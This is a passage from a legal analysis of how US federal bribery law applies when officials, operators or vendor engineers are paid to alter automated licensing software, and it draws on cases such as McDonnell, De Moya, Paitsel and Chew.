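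The opposite mistake is more troubling. Suppose the applicant offers $5,000 to what he believes is a clerk, but a program is writing the replies. The applicant has the same intent as an ordinary briber and has done everything an ordinary briber would do. In most areas of criminal law, this would be a natural case for a charge of attempt, but an attempt is a federal crime only if a particular statute makes it one. The payer's offence in section 201(b) covers giving, offering and promising. Including offers achieves much of what an attempt law would, since the official need not accept, but there must still be a person to receive the offer.

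Prosecutors could compare the message to an unopened letter offering the Administrator money, since the writer of that letter has arguably made the Administrator an offer. The comparison is untested, but it is reasonable if the applicant addressed the message to a human official and weak if the applicant addressed it to the program. Undercover investigations do not raise the same difficulty, because an FBI agent who poses as a corrupt clerk is at least a federal employee.

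Two applicants who planned the offer together might be easier to prosecute. Conspiracy is a separate offence that punishes the agreement to commit a crime, generally even if that crime turns out to be impossible. The applicants agreed to commit bribery if both believed they would be bribing a clerk, but not if both knew they were dealing with software.

### Overriding one record

In the second route, the applicant pays an operator to change one result. The closest recent case, *United States of America v. Andre De Moya*, concerns tax records in the District of Columbia. Judge Pan (2026) upheld the convictions of De Moya, a part-owner of several nightclubs, and Anthony Merritt, a go-between who called himself an expediter. They had bribed Vincent Slater, who supervised the tax office's Adjustment Unit. The unit corrected inaccurate tax bills when taxpayers complained and sent supporting documents.

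Slater took cash to lower the clubs' debts in the office's computer system. As a supervisor, he could not adjust records under his own name, so he used his coworkers' accounts. He sometimes forged documents to make the reductions look like settlements. As proof, he gave Merritt photographs of computer screens showing the lower amounts. One club's bill fell by about $216,000. Clients typically paid Merritt and Slater half of what they saved, and the city lost about $2.3 million. An audit exposed the scheme when it found several large reductions with no paperwork.

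Pan described each bribe as "an identifiable price for an identifiable official act". That description strongly supports treating a paid override as an official act, but the defendants had not argued otherwise. De Moya said he had thought the payments were legitimate fees, and both men challenged the jury instructions on other grounds. The trial judge had instructed the jury on breaches of official duty as well as official acts. The court therefore assumed that changing a record was an official act, without having to defend that assumption. Still, three judges with *McDonnell* before them saw no difficulty with it.

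Like Slater, an operator who changes a score from 62 to 70 alters one person's record, and the government then treats that person differently. Slater's use of other people's accounts suggests that an employee can perform an official act without permission to make the change. But Slater ran a unit whose job was to adjust tax bills. An operator may be responsible only for keeping the software running, and could argue that the override interfered with the Administrator's decision but was not itself a decision.

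Prosecutors can reply that the application may be pending before "any" public official, so it need not be the operator's to decide. They can also argue that the definition covers an "action" as well as a "decision", and that turning a refusal into a grant is an action that settles the application. *Birdsall* would also help them if operators routinely correct scores by hand. These arguments make the override the strongest case for official-act bribery among the five routes, although no court has applied them to an employee with purely technical duties.

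A defence that nothing was pending because the software had already refused the licence should usually fail. The definition includes matters that "may by law be brought" before an official, and a refused applicant can normally reapply or ask the agency to reconsider. Similarly, the tax bills in *De Moya* already existed when Slater reduced them.

Regular payments would be harder to prosecute than separate payments for each record. The trial judge in *De Moya* told the jury that it could convict on a "pattern" of payments in exchange for a "pattern" of being influenced. Pan thought this instruction was in tension with Supreme Court decisions that require a link to a specific official act. She found the error harmless because the evidence showed separate payments for separate reductions. She also noted that several payments can buy several official acts, so prosecutors need not match each payment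 to a single act. A company that paid an operator $1,000 a month to "look after" its applications might still have a defence if nobody could show which applications the parties had in mind.

In one of the tax reductions, Slater removed everything that the nightclub Echostage owed so that it could renew its alcohol licence. If a licensing system checked tax records automatically, a bribed tax employee could cause a licence to be issued without tampering with that system. Under the reasoning in *De Moya*, prosecutors could rely on the tax reduction as the official act and would not have to decide who, if anyone, granted the licence.

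The briber might instead pay a manager to order the override. Under *McDonnell*, pressuring another official counts as an official act, but only if the pressure is to perform an official act. The case against the manager would therefore depend on whether the operator's override is itself an official act.

### Lowering the passing score for everyone

In the third route, the operator lowers the passing score from 70 to 60. One could object that the passing score is a general setting, not the "specific and focused" matter that *McDonnell* requires.

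The facts of *McDonnell* largely answer this objection. One matter the Supreme Court accepted was whether the health plan for Virginia's state employees would cover Anatabloc. That decision would have affected everyone in the plan, but it was still a single yes-or-no question. Whether the passing score should be 70 or 60 is just as definite. A matter can affect many people and still be specific, as a vote on a bill is.

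A more serious difficulty is that the matter must involve a "formal exercise of governmental power". A decision to change the passing score easily qualifies if the Administrator sets it in a signed order, but there is hardly any formality if a technician chooses it from a menu on a settings page, even though the effect is the same. There may also be nothing pending, because nobody has proposed a change. Prosecutors would have to argue that the passing score is something the Administrator could lawfully consider, and that the operator acted on that question without permission. This is a plausible reading of "may by law be brought", but a court would have to treat a secret change of settings as equivalent to an agency determination.

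The alternative is to treat the applicant's own licence as the matter and the new setting as an action on it. The applicant paid for one licence, and the licences for strangers were a side effect. The defence would point out that the operator never opened the application, and that the Court in *McDonnell* refused to count every action "somehow related" to a matter. But the Court was concerned with meetings and calls that left the decision to somebody else, whereas lowering the passing score to 60 leaves no further decision to make about an applicant who scored 62.

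This second theory seems stronger if the application is already in the system and the parties know its score. A message asking the operator to "get it below 62" would be valuable evidence. If a company pays for an easier standard before it has applied for anything, prosecutors would do better to treat the passing score itself as the matter.

### Paying to change who decides

The nearest precedent for this kind of change is *Lindberg*. Greg Lindberg owned insurance businesses in North Carolina and offered money to have the regulator who reviewed them replaced. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion, in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Greg E. Lindberg*, Jacqueline Obusek, a senior deputy in the state's insurance department, was worried about how much these businesses had invested in other companies he owned. Such investments can be hard to turn into cash when policyholders need to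 be paid.

Lindberg and a consultant, John Gray, asked the elected Insurance Commissioner, Mike Causey, to put someone else in charge of overseeing Lindberg's companies. They first wanted him to hire one of Lindberg's executives. When Causey worried about how that would look, they settled for Debbie Walker, a department employee. In return, they discussed providing $500,000 to $2 million in support for his re-election. Causey was working with the FBI and recorded the meetings.

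The charges concerned Obusek's replacement rather than any ruling on the companies' investments. The trial judge told the jury that replacing her "would constitute an official act" and stopped the defence from arguing otherwise. Both prosecutors and the defence had asked the judge to leave the point to the jury. The Fourth Circuit vacated the convictions because a jury must decide every element of a crime, including how the law applies to the facts. The court did not decide whether the replacement was an official act.

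The defence wanted to tell the jury that reassigning work is nothing like a lawsuit, a hearing or an administrative determination. But the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit had held in *United States v. Fattah* (2019) that a congressman performed an official act when he hired a lobbyist's girlfriend, so at least some staffing decisions count as official acts.

An operator who lowers a passing score, or swaps one scoring model for another, also changes how the agency will decide cases without deciding any of them. This conduct is closer to an official act than the replacement in *Lindberg* in one respect, because Walker might have been as strict as Obusek, while software with a passing score of 60 will pass an applicant with 62. It is further from an official act in another, because Causey had authority over his own staff, while an operator may have no authority over the passing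 score.

*Lindberg* is an even closer match if the bribe affects only where a case is sent, as it apparently did at the port in Madagascar. The briber is then paying for a friendlier decision-maker and hoping to get the result they want.

A later case, *United States v. Weiss*, suggests that courts may be cautious about such arrangements. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of James Weiss, who had paid an Illinois legislator to support a change in gambling law, even though the judge had told the jury that promoting the passage of legislation was an official act. The court distinguished *Lindberg* partly because replacing a deputy is not "at the epicenter of an official's duties", whereas promoting legislation is. It also stressed that Weiss had been free to argue to the jury that there was no official act. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reads the two decisions as describing a continuum,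 with a legislator's vote at one end and the choice of who reviews an application at the other. A change to software settings would probably fall nearer the second end, where it is less certain that an act is official.

*Who Decides What Is an 'Official Act' In a Bribery Case?* (Abramowitz and Sack, 2025) explains that appellate rulings conflict on how far a judge may decide for the jury whether something is an official act. A judge in the first case about software settings would be safer leaving that question to the jury. Two juries could then reach different answers about the same kind of change, which would leave operators and their lawyers with little guidance.

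### Training data and human sign-off

Some scoring software learns from past cases instead of following written rules. An operator could take money to relabel old applications so that the software learns to favour companies like the briber's. This is harder to fit into *McDonnell*'s definition of an official act than an override is, because the old applications are closed and the briber may not have submitted a new one yet.

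The part of *McDonnell* that covers advice to another official does not help prosecutors if the software issues licences by itself. The false labels go into the software, which is not an official, and nobody receives them as advice.

The case would be stronger in two situations. First, the operator might train the software to approve any application containing a particular phrase, and give the phrase only to the briber. That is much like an override made in advance, and prosecutors could treat it as an action on the briber's future application. Second, the agency might require an official to approve each new version of the software before it is used. That approval is a person's decision, and an operator who supplies false data or test results is giving corrupt advice about it.

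If a person signs off on the decision, prosecutors can also make the advice argument in individual cases. Suppose an operator raises a score from 62 to 78 and an official approves the licence after looking at it. The operator has falsified information that another official relies on, much as the field officers did in *Birdsall*. The defence could argue that the score is the software's output and not the operator's advice, but a false figure has the same effect whether the operator types it into a memo or a database.

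The advice argument can succeed even if the approving official does not read the file carefully, because the test is whether the operator knew or intended that the official would rely on the score. An official who approves everything in the queue may therefore make a bribed operator easier to convict while doing almost nothing to prevent the bribe. If the agency later removes the approval step to save time, prosecutors lose the advice argument and must show that changing the score was itself an official act.

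### The *Parker* ruling after *McDonnell*

If *Parker* is still good law, much of this argument is unnecessary. In *United States of America versus Joann A Parker; Ralph Parker*, Garza (1998) held that a clerk who forged benefit approvals on her office computer had performed official acts, although she had no authority to approve anything. *McDonnell* did not mention *Parker*, but it undermines some of *Parker*'s reasoning.

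Garza relied partly on *Birdsall*, which the Supreme Court later read more narrowly in *McDonnell*, and on a Senate report that described an official act as any decision or action taken in an official capacity. His holding on the use of government computers to create fraudulent documents now looks too broad, because it does not separately require that the documents decide anything. A clerk who sold a forged employment letter intended for a landlord would be covered by Garza's holding but probably not by *McDonnell*.

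The result in *Parker* is easier to defend than the reasoning. The benefit appeals were agency determinations about named people, and they were pending before a judge. Parker's letters caused the agency to pay. A court could therefore accept that she took an action on those appeals, without adopting Garza's broader statement about computers.

Later D.C. Circuit decisions are consistent with this narrower version. The D.C. Circuit (2007) did not accept the searches in *Valdes* as official acts, and in *Paitsel* it conceded that the FBI agent "could not be convicted of an 'official act' offense", according to Quinn Emanuel. Slater, by contrast, had changed tax bills, and the court in *De Moya* treated each change as an official act without citing *Parker*.

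Because the charge in *Parker* was official-duty bribery, a later court could also treat everything Garza wrote about official acts as unnecessary to the result. Prosecutors can cite the case to argue that an operator's override is an official act, but they would be wise not to depend on it.

### Fair notice and the purpose of the law

A defendant would invoke the rule of lenity and the concern for fair notice in *McDonnell*, because an operator might not know that a settings page could be a "question" or "matter".

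The argument is not very persuasive when applied to someone who secretly takes cash to change a result. Few operators would be surprised to learn that this is a crime, and Slater's forged paperwork suggests that he knew it. The official-duty offence probably covers the same payment and carries the same maximum sentence. But that offence weakens the case for stretching the definition of an official act, because selling licences would still be a crime under a narrow reading.

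Prosecutors can rely on the statute's purpose. If only a human decision can be an official act, an agency narrows the bribery law each time it replaces an examiner with software. Congress never voted for that change, and the public is harmed no less when a bribe alters a program's output. In *Dixson*, the Court used the law's history and purpose to resolve ambiguous words against the defendants.

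Arguments from the statute's purpose are strongest when its words could describe something a person did. They could persuade a court that an operator's override is an "action" on an application even though the operator lacked authority, and perhaps that setting a lower passing score is one too. They cannot make a chat program a "person", and they give a court little basis for finding that a public official made a decision when no official did anything.

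The court's reading would also affect gifts made afterwards, because the gratuity offence covers only official acts. Suppose a scanning error lowers an applicant's score, an operator corrects it, and the applicant later sends the operator $500 in thanks. If the correction is an official act, the gift may be a crime, as it would be if a human examiner had corrected the same mistake. If it is not, section 201 would not bar the operator from keeping the money, although ethics rules on gifts might.

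## Bribing agency staff to break an official duty

If a court decides that only the Administrator could act on the application, an operator who sells an override may not have performed an official act. The operator has still broken the agency's rules for money, and has probably put false information into its records. Section 201 covers the first as official-duty bribery and the second as fraud bribery, and neither provision uses the term "official act".

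### The aviation inspector

In the Eleventh Circuit case *United States v. Fernandez* (2022), a defendant tried to reintroduce the term "official act" through the jury instructions. Manuel Fernandez inspected aircraft repair stations in Florida for the Federal Aviation Administration. The owners of one station paid him about $180,000, some of it as wages for his mother, and gave him basketball tickets and a four-day cruise. He told them when inspections were coming, passed on financial information about their competitors, and got a contact at Delta Air Lines to steal repair manuals for them.

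Much of this conduct would probably fail the *McDonnell* test, because warning a company about an inspection decides nothing. Fernandez asked the trial judge to tell the jury that an "official duty" requires a decision or action on something like a lawsuit or an agency determination. The judge refused, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the refusal. If a breach of duty also had to be an official act, official-duty bribery would cover only what official-act bribery already covers. The court borrowed a distinction from *United States v. Alfisi*, a 2002 Second Circuit decision, between payments to sway an official's judgment or discretion (official-act bribery) and payments for acts that "directly violate a specific duty" (official-duty bribery).

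The court also thought that the constitutional concerns in *McDonnell* did not fit this case. Fernandez was a federal employee, so the prosecution did not intrude on a state, and someone who breaks a specific duty for money has little basis for claiming a lack of warning. The court took "official duty" to mean job responsibilities "as dictated by governing statutes, rules, and regulations", and left the jury to decide what those responsibilities were. That definition is useful but carries little authority. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and the judges did not need their own definition to reject the one Fernandez proposed.

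### Thirty searches for a friend

The leading case is *Paitsel*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in August 2025 by two votes to one. In Washington, an owner who wants to sell a rented home must first give the tenant a chance to buy it, and the tenant may sell that right to anyone. Brian Bailey bought these rights and resold them for a profit. He bribed a local government employee for notices that named the tenants, and turned to his friend David Paitsel, an FBI special agent, to help him find the tenants.

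Paitsel looked the tenants up in CLEAR, a commercial database that Thomson Reuters compiles from public records and private sources, including credit bureaus. He ran about 30 searches, and Bailey gave him at least $6,500. A jury convicted Paitsel of official-duty bribery and conspiracy in October 2022, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

Paitsel argued on appeal that the payments were thank-you gifts. This was a serious defence, because section 201 has no gratuity offence for breaches of duty and Bailey had paid after the searches. But Bailey's emails repeatedly combined promises with new requests. One email told Paitsel that a tenant's information would earn him $5,000 if the deal paid off, and also asked about another tenant. Paitsel replied with the information that day. The court thought the gift explanation was plausible only for the earliest searches, between February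 and April 2017.

The harder question was whether Paitsel had broken an *official* duty, since nobody had assigned him to look for tenants. Judge Wilkins, writing for the majority, held that Paitsel's conduct fell within his official duties because it was made possible by the combination of his FBI position, which gave him access to a specialised FBI database, and his "affirmative representation while using that database, as required by law", that he was doing official investigative work.

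Wilkins considered a broader test, under which an official duty could extend beyond an employee's day-to-day tasks. He found support for it in the old bribery cases and in other statutes. For example, prison food-service workers who broke up a fight were performing official duties under the law against assaulting federal officers. He wrote that the broader test would "certainly cover Paitsel's conduct", but the court did not "definitively adopt" it. The court also did not decide whether prosecutors can rely on the ethics regulations that apply to every federal employee.

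The trial judge defined Paitsel's duty more broadly than the holding did, telling the jury that it was "not to use government resources for nonofficial business". Paitsel could not challenge this on appeal because his own lawyers had proposed the wording. The majority asked whether the evidence would satisfy a properly instructed jury, and upheld the conviction on narrower grounds. If a defendant objects to such an instruction at trial, a later court will have a better chance to decide how general a duty may be.

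### The part played by privacy law

The words "as required by law" in the holding refer mainly to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The Act limits what banks and other financial institutions may disclose about their customers, and the limits still apply after a company like Thomson Reuters receives the information. Law-enforcement investigation is one of the permitted uses. Thomson Reuters therefore requires each CLEAR user to select a permitted purpose, and warns that a false answer violates its terms and "certain federal and state laws". Paitsel selected a law-enforcement purpose for nearly every search.

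This let the majority treat the restriction as more than an office rule about computers. Wilkins compared Paitsel to an agent who walks into a bank, shows his credentials, and demands a customer's file while pretending to be on a case. Such an agent would clearly break an official duty, and the database had merely "brought the bank to Paitsel". The majority also cited FBI training and regulations on database use, and noted that Paitsel had sent Bailey at least one tenant's Social Security number.

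### Judge Randolph's dissent

Judge Randolph thought that Paitsel had not committed bribery. He reasoned that a person breaks an official duty under section 201 only when performing official acts, because the Supreme Court repeatedly described bribery as an exchange for an "official act" in *Sun-Diamond*, *McDonnell* and *Snyder*. The majority replied that this reading would make the official-duty offence redundant. The majority's argument is stronger, because none of the three cases involved a charge of official-duty bribery, and judges often use "official act" as shorthand for whatever the bribe was meant to buy.

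Randolph's next objection is harder to dismiss. Under *Valdes*, the decision on the detective's licence-plate searches, Paitsel could not have committed the gratuity offence, which carries two years. Randolph asked how Paitsel could then be guilty of the greater offence, which carries fifteen. The majority answered that a gratuity is a lesser version only of official-act bribery, and that Congress chose to draft the section that way. The majority read the text correctly, but the result is still odd.

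Randolph also worried about ordinary employees. By his count, the federal government has more than 300,000 databases, and private companies often write the terms for using them. An employee who ignores such terms to fetch a Westlaw case for a friend, expecting a box of chocolates, would now risk 15 years in prison. The majority replied that prosecutors must prove a corrupt state of mind, which is more than carelessness, and that the payment "actually influence[d]" the breach. These requirements protect an employee who does a favour and later receives chocolates, but they give less protection to one who agrees to do it for a bottle of wine, since a bribe can be "anything of value" and the statute sets no minimum.

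Randolph's remaining objection was that the rule came from a Canadian company, whose on-screen warning also covered information that had never come from a bank. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act was a civil statute, the indictment did not charge a violation of it, and the jury instructions did not mention it. A Thomson Reuters manager had testified that telephone numbers were not personal identifying information. Randolph compared the case to *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court had refused to treat every breach of a computer-use policy as computer fraud.

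The majority answered that Thomson Reuters was carrying out limits set by Congress, and that federal law restricted Paitsel's access, whereas Van Buren had broken only his department's policy. It also pointed out that the indictment quoted the warning screen and that prosecutors had told the jury about the act without objection. Relying on federal law answers the complaint about private companies but narrows the ruling. If federal law is what separates Paitsel from Van Buren, the case does not establish that breaking an agency's internal policy for money is enough for bribery.

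### The petition and a later conviction

Paitsel asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyer, Lopez (2025), argued that the ruling had expanded the meaning of "official act" in defiance of *McDonnell*. That argument fits the ruling poorly, because the D.C. Circuit had accepted that the searches were not official acts. Lopez also quoted two lawyers, Daniel Koffmann and Michael Bloom, who called the ruling a "work-around" for *McDonnell*. On their reading, prosecutors now need only find something an official could not have done without the job. This reading leaves out the second half of the holding, the false statement of an official purpose.

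The petition was more effective in showing how hard it is to draw a line. It reproduced an exchange in which Judge Millett, who later joined the majority, asked why she could follow a basketball tournament on her work computer but could not use it to find telephone numbers for Bailey. The government's lawyer replied that an employer provides a Westlaw account because of the job, while anyone can use Google. Millett pointed out that her computer account came with the job too. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 15 December 2025, with no noted dissent (*Order List*, 2025). Such a refusal sets no precedent.

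The next official-duty case, the D.C. Circuit's unpublished judgment in *United States v. Forrest* (2026), did little to settle the scope of the offence. Vincent Forrest, a Washington police officer, had sent about 25 accident victims' names a day to a woman who found clients for injury lawyers. She paid him $1,200 to $1,800 a week in cash. An audit found that he had opened 4,383 crash reports in about four months, compared with 51 in the previous two years, and that he went straight to the section with the victims' contact details. He had opened 1,691 of the reports on days off.

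Forrest did not dispute on appeal that he had broken a duty. He argued only that he had not acted corruptly. The D.C. Circuit pointed to his encrypted messages, an excuse he had invented for a supervisor, and his denials to the FBI. The judgment is therefore more useful for understanding how to prove corruption than for understanding what "official duty" means. Automated systems often keep records that would provide similar evidence, such as logs showing that an operator suddenly made hundreds of overrides or made them on days off.

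### Where an operator's duties come from

A duty is easiest to prove against an operator when a statute or regulation fixes the setting itself. If a regulation requires a score of 70, an operator who arranges a licence for someone with 62 has broken it, and the jury need not decide who made the licensing decision. A statute that says only that the Administrator "shall determine" applications is less helpful because it places the duty on the Administrator, although it also implies that a technician must not determine them.

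Most of the rules an operator encounters are less formal. They include limits on who may open a record, a manual on when to correct one, and perhaps a requirement that a second employee approve each change. The Eleventh Circuit's definition in *Fernandez* would cover many of these, because it refers to "rules" as well as statutes. *Paitsel* gives weaker support, because the majority never said whether the FBI's own rules would have been enough without the privacy act. An agency's access policy is a better basis for an official duty than the terms Randolph criticised, because the government wrote it. His objection would apply again if the agency simply adopted its vendor's terms of use.

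The Supreme Court held in *Birdsall* that settled practice can also create duties. If operators have always attached a document to every manual correction, though no written rule requires it, an operator who makes an undocumented override for money has departed from that practice. Custom may also help the defence, because if supervisors have tolerated informal corrections for years, a jury may doubt that the written rule against them was ever in force.

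Some official duties require staff to keep information secret. Prosecutors were bringing bribery cases over the disclosure of confidential government records as early as 1905, according to the D.C. Circuit. An operator who sells the weights that the software gives to each answer could face a similar charge, but only if the agency keeps those weights confidential.

### The override and the lower passing score

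Official-duty bribery fits better than any other charge when the applicant pays for an override of one record, which is the second route. Many systems require operators to give a reason for a manual change. An operator who selects "data correction" when there was nothing to correct has used access that came with the job and given a false official reason for using it, much as Paitsel did. The match with *Paitsel* is closest if a statute or regulation requires the reason, because the holding referred to a statement required by law. The majority also cited *Parker*, the case of the clerk who forged benefit decisions, to support treating misuse of a government computer system as a breach of duty.

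The offence may not cover a paid override that corrects a real error. If a scanning error has lowered the applicant's score, the rules may require the operator to correct it. If the operator demands $500 to do so, it is hard to call the correction itself a violation, because the operator had a duty to make it. Prosecutors could argue that the operator broke a rule against taking private pay for government work, or they could charge official-act bribery instead and argue that the correction was an official act.

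In the third route, the operator lowers the passing score from 70 to 60 for everyone. Charging official-duty bribery removes the main difficulty, because that offence does not require a specific matter pending before an official. Prosecutors therefore need not choose between the passing score and the applicant's own licence. The benefit to strangers is also irrelevant. If the Administrator set the score by signed order and the operator secretly changed it for money, the operator clearly breached an official duty.

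The applicant's liability is slightly less certain than the official's. The statute punishes an official for breaching an "official duty", but it punishes the payer for inducing a breach of the official's "lawful duty". The D.C. Circuit expressly left open how the two phrases relate. An applicant who pays for a secret change to a score probably satisfies either one, but might argue that they did not know the agency's internal rules. That argument is weaker when the request is more obviously improper.

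### When no rule governs the setting

An agency may have no written rule about who can change the passing score. The operator might be able to change it without approval, on a settings page that the manual does not mention. A defendant could then argue that there was no official duty to break.

Prosecutors might find an official duty in the job itself. According to a treatise that the D.C. Circuit quoted, an officer can commit bribery without a "particular duty" over the desired action, provided the action concerns a subject over which the officer has a general duty. Someone employed to run the licensing software arguably has a general duty to run it according to the agency's criteria. But this argument is close to the broader test that the court described and did not adopt. It would also fail if the payment was for something unconnected with the employee's work, such as an accountant guessing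 a colleague's password.

The duty may instead come from a general rule of conduct, though older decisions differ in emphasis. According to the Eleventh Circuit's summary of *United States v. Gjieli* (1983), the Sixth Circuit upheld a payer's conviction based on a duty to "uphold the laws of all governments within the United States". In *United States v. Morlang* (1975), the Fourth Circuit accepted rules against outside pay for government work and against using public office for private gain. But it rejected a duty not to "impede Government efficiency or economy" as too vague, at least when no evidence connected the bribes to that purpose.

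The rule against using public office for private gain is clear enough, but anyone who takes a bribe breaks it. If breaking that rule were always sufficient, every bribe would be official-duty bribery, and prosecutors would never have to prove an official act. A court that takes *McDonnell* seriously should require a duty that the operator would have broken by changing the score even without the money.

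If no rule governed the score, the agency may have trusted the operator to choose it. Official-act bribery is then easier to argue, because the operator was exercising judgment on the agency's behalf, and *Alfisi* tied that offence to the exercise of judgment. The case is harder if the operator could log in but had no instructions and no authority to choose the score. A jury would have little sympathy for that operator, but a judge might struggle to explain which duty the operator broke.

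### False entries that lead the software to pay

Prosecutors who charge fraud bribery don't have to identify an official duty that the employee broke. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Chew* (2026) is an example in which an employee corrupted the records on which a payment depended. Angela Chew was a temporary loan specialist at the Small Business Administration, which made emergency loans to businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. She also had a private consulting firm that charged applicants $1,000 per application, and her sister filled in the forms with false financial information.

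Chew then helped the applications through from inside the agency. It had refused one applicant because his firm was a brokerage, so she noted in the file that it was not and recommended that her colleagues reopen the case. The applicant received $150,000 and paid her $2,000. She changed the status of another application that the system had flagged as a duplicate, and sent messages about altering an applicant's credit score. When someone told her of a problem with an application, she replied that it was "fixable" and that she just had to "navigate the system". A jury convicted her of fraud bribery, conspiracy and wire fraud, and the judge sentenced her to eight years in prison.

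She could not approve loans. A team leader did that, usually after looking over the file for problems without fully rechecking her work. On appeal, she challenged the judge's refusal to postpone the trial a third time and denied being a public official. She did not dispute that her conduct was otherwise fraud bribery. The Eleventh Circuit replied that an employee of a federal agency is a public official, whatever her rank. It did not matter that the sentencing judge had called her role essentially clerical. Most operators would therefore be public officials too, including temporary staff who work from home. The opinion quotes the usual language about official acts, but nobody had argued that fraud bribery requires an official act, so it should not be read as deciding that question.

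The fraud must be "on the United States", and Chew's false note would have cost the government the same $150,000 if software, rather than a team leader, had given the final approval. The defence could argue that fraud means deceiving somebody and that a program cannot be deceived. No court has ruled on this argument under section 201. But the statute also covers an official who helps to "make opportunity" for a fraud, and an agency that pays based on its own records is relying on them in any ordinary sense. An employee who took money to mark a veteran's death as service-connected, knowing that the VA's software would then pay the family every month, would be a strong candidate for this charge.

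The licence cases are harder to charge as fraud. If the operator replaces the applicant's 62 with a 70, the record contains a false score, but the government loses only a correct decision, not money. Prosecutors could cite *Hammerschmidt v. United States* (1924), in which the Supreme Court read "defraud the United States" in the federal conspiracy law to include obstructing government work by deceit, but courts would have to extend that reading to section 201. Lowering the passing score is even harder to charge because the new setting is not a false statement about anyone. Prosecutors would need to show some other deception, such as a false explanation in the change log.

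A charge of fraud bribery is most useful when the operator makes no decision and no false entry. Suppose a contractor pays an operator to switch off the check for duplicate invoices and then bills the agency twice for the same work. The operator has allowed a fraud, or made an opportunity for one, without acting on any individual claim.

### How far these offences reach

The case law on both offences is thin. *Paitsel* binds the federal trial court in Washington, but *Fernandez*, *Forrest* and *Chew* are unpublished, and the Supreme Court has never defined an official duty under the present section. Another circuit could adopt the broader test that the D.C. Circuit left open, or agree with Randolph.

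Both offences require the person bribed to be a public official. A federal operator easily meets this requirement, as in Chew's case. An engineer at the company that built the software may have the same password and make the same change, but bribing the engineer to breach the company's contract is official-duty bribery only if the engineer is also a public official.

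## Bribing the vendor that builds or runs the system

In the fourth route to a licence, the applicant pays a vendor engineer to change the weights in the scoring software. Section 201 covers that payment only if the engineer is a public official. A private employee can qualify under the public-trust test in *Dixson*, but vendors' employees do very different jobs, and many have no federal responsibilities.

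### Three vendor employees

An engineer who works on a standard scoring package that the vendor sells to both banks and agencies is probably not a public official. In *Dixson*, the U.S. Supreme Court required "some degree of official responsibility for carrying out a federal program or policy". An engineer who writes the same product for every customer has no federal policy to carry out and may not know which agencies use it. An applicant could pay this engineer to hide code that favours applications containing a certain phrase, and that code might determine the outcome of hundreds of federal licence applications. Even then, the definition depends on the engineer's position, not on their power to damage a federal programme.

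An engineer who sets an agency's eligibility rules has a much weaker defence. The engineer reads the regulations, proposes a weight for each answer and tests the results, and agency staff approve the settings. The nearest precedent is the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Kenney* (1999). Ronnie Kenney's employer, BDM, supplied technical staff to the Air Force and assigned him to a contract for runway markers. He had no power to bind the government, but Air Force officials gave his advice great weight and told the manufacturer's owner that Kenney would decide whether to approve a substitute rubber mat. Kenney offered to approve a cheaper mat in return for half the savings, and cheaper shipping boxes for $100 a box, but the owner reported him.

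A jury convicted Kenney of seeking gratuities, and he argued on appeal that he had only made non-binding recommendations. The court held that a public official need not be the final decision-maker if their input carries enough weight to influence the outcome. It also accepted a jury instruction that counted as a public official anyone who "processes or evaluates information for use by others" in official decisions, although it conceded that those words could be too broad on their own. This reasoning applies well to an engineer whose proposed weights an agency adopts, but less well to one who only types in weights that agency staff have chosen, because nobody relies on the second engineer's judgment.

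A contractor's employee who runs the software that makes the decisions is almost certainly a public official. Such employees load the applications, deal with errors and release the results, much as private companies now review some Medicare requests. In *United States v. Hang* (1996), which the Eleventh Circuit relied on in Kenney's case, the defendant screened applications for low-income housing at a public corporation in Minnesota. He could not rent anyone an apartment, but he was responsible for the accuracy of the applicants' files, and his superiors approved his recommendations largely as a formality. If software grants licences without anyone's approval, the person who runs it has at least as much influence as Hang had.

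Calling the work "technical support" in the contract would probably not change these answers. Kenney pointed to Defense Department policies that reserve certain functions for government employees, but the court said those policies did not define official responsibility under section 201. In *United States v. Madeoy* (1990), the D.C. Circuit treated a private appraiser of property as a public official because the government guaranteed loans on his recommendation after only limited review. It did so despite a regulation stating that such appraisers were not the government's agents.

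The engineer in the licence example can alter the weights in one agency's working system. That work is much closer to Kenney's job than to selling a standard package, so the engineer is probably a public official and the applicant can be guilty of bribing one. The answer could change if the vendor's product team makes the alteration in an ordinary software update for all its customers, because the agency would get the same corrupt result from somebody with no official role.

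### Which bribery offence fits the engineer

An engineer might also sell access to a colleague's system. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2010), two engineers worked for private firms under contract to the Army Corps of Engineers after Hurricane Katrina. Raul Miranda helped review sealed bids for rebuilding a levee near New Orleans. Kern Wilson, who sat at the next desk, worked on other projects. The two men gave Elizabeth Heinrich the Corps's list of weaknesses in one company's bid. She hoped to sell that company sand and dirt, and each man expected 25 cents for every cubic yard she sold. Miranda also gave the selection committee questions that he knew would help the bidder.

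Wilson argued that he was not a public official because the levee was outside his duties. The court disagreed because the definition does not require the bribed person to be acting within their official functions. His work on other rebuilding projects was a position of public trust and put him close to the information. He received 70 months in prison. The opinion is unpublished, so it carries limited weight, but its reasoning would cover a contractor who maintains an agency's payroll system and uses that access to get into the licensing software.

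Prosecutors charged Wilson with fraud bribery. That charge is as hard to apply to a licence when an engineer takes the bribe as when an operator does. A defendant charged with official-act bribery could object that the weights are a general setting, but that objection is weaker if an agency official approves each new set of weights on the engineer's advice.

Official-duty bribery will often be the simplest charge. The Fifth Circuit applied it in 2001 to a guard whose private employer held a contract with the immigration service. An engineer's duties are less familiar than a guard's, so prosecutors would want a document that sets them out. Wilson and Miranda had signed a statement that bid information is confidential government property. A similar statement about the scoring weights would help show that an engineer owed a duty to the government, not only to an employer.

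### When a contractor owes the public honest service

Prosecutors can also charge honest-services fraud, which does not depend on section 201's definition of a public official. Since *Skilling*, it has covered only bribes and kickbacks that breach a fiduciary duty (a duty to act loyally for someone else). Government employees owe that duty to the public, but it is less clear whether a vendor's engineer does.

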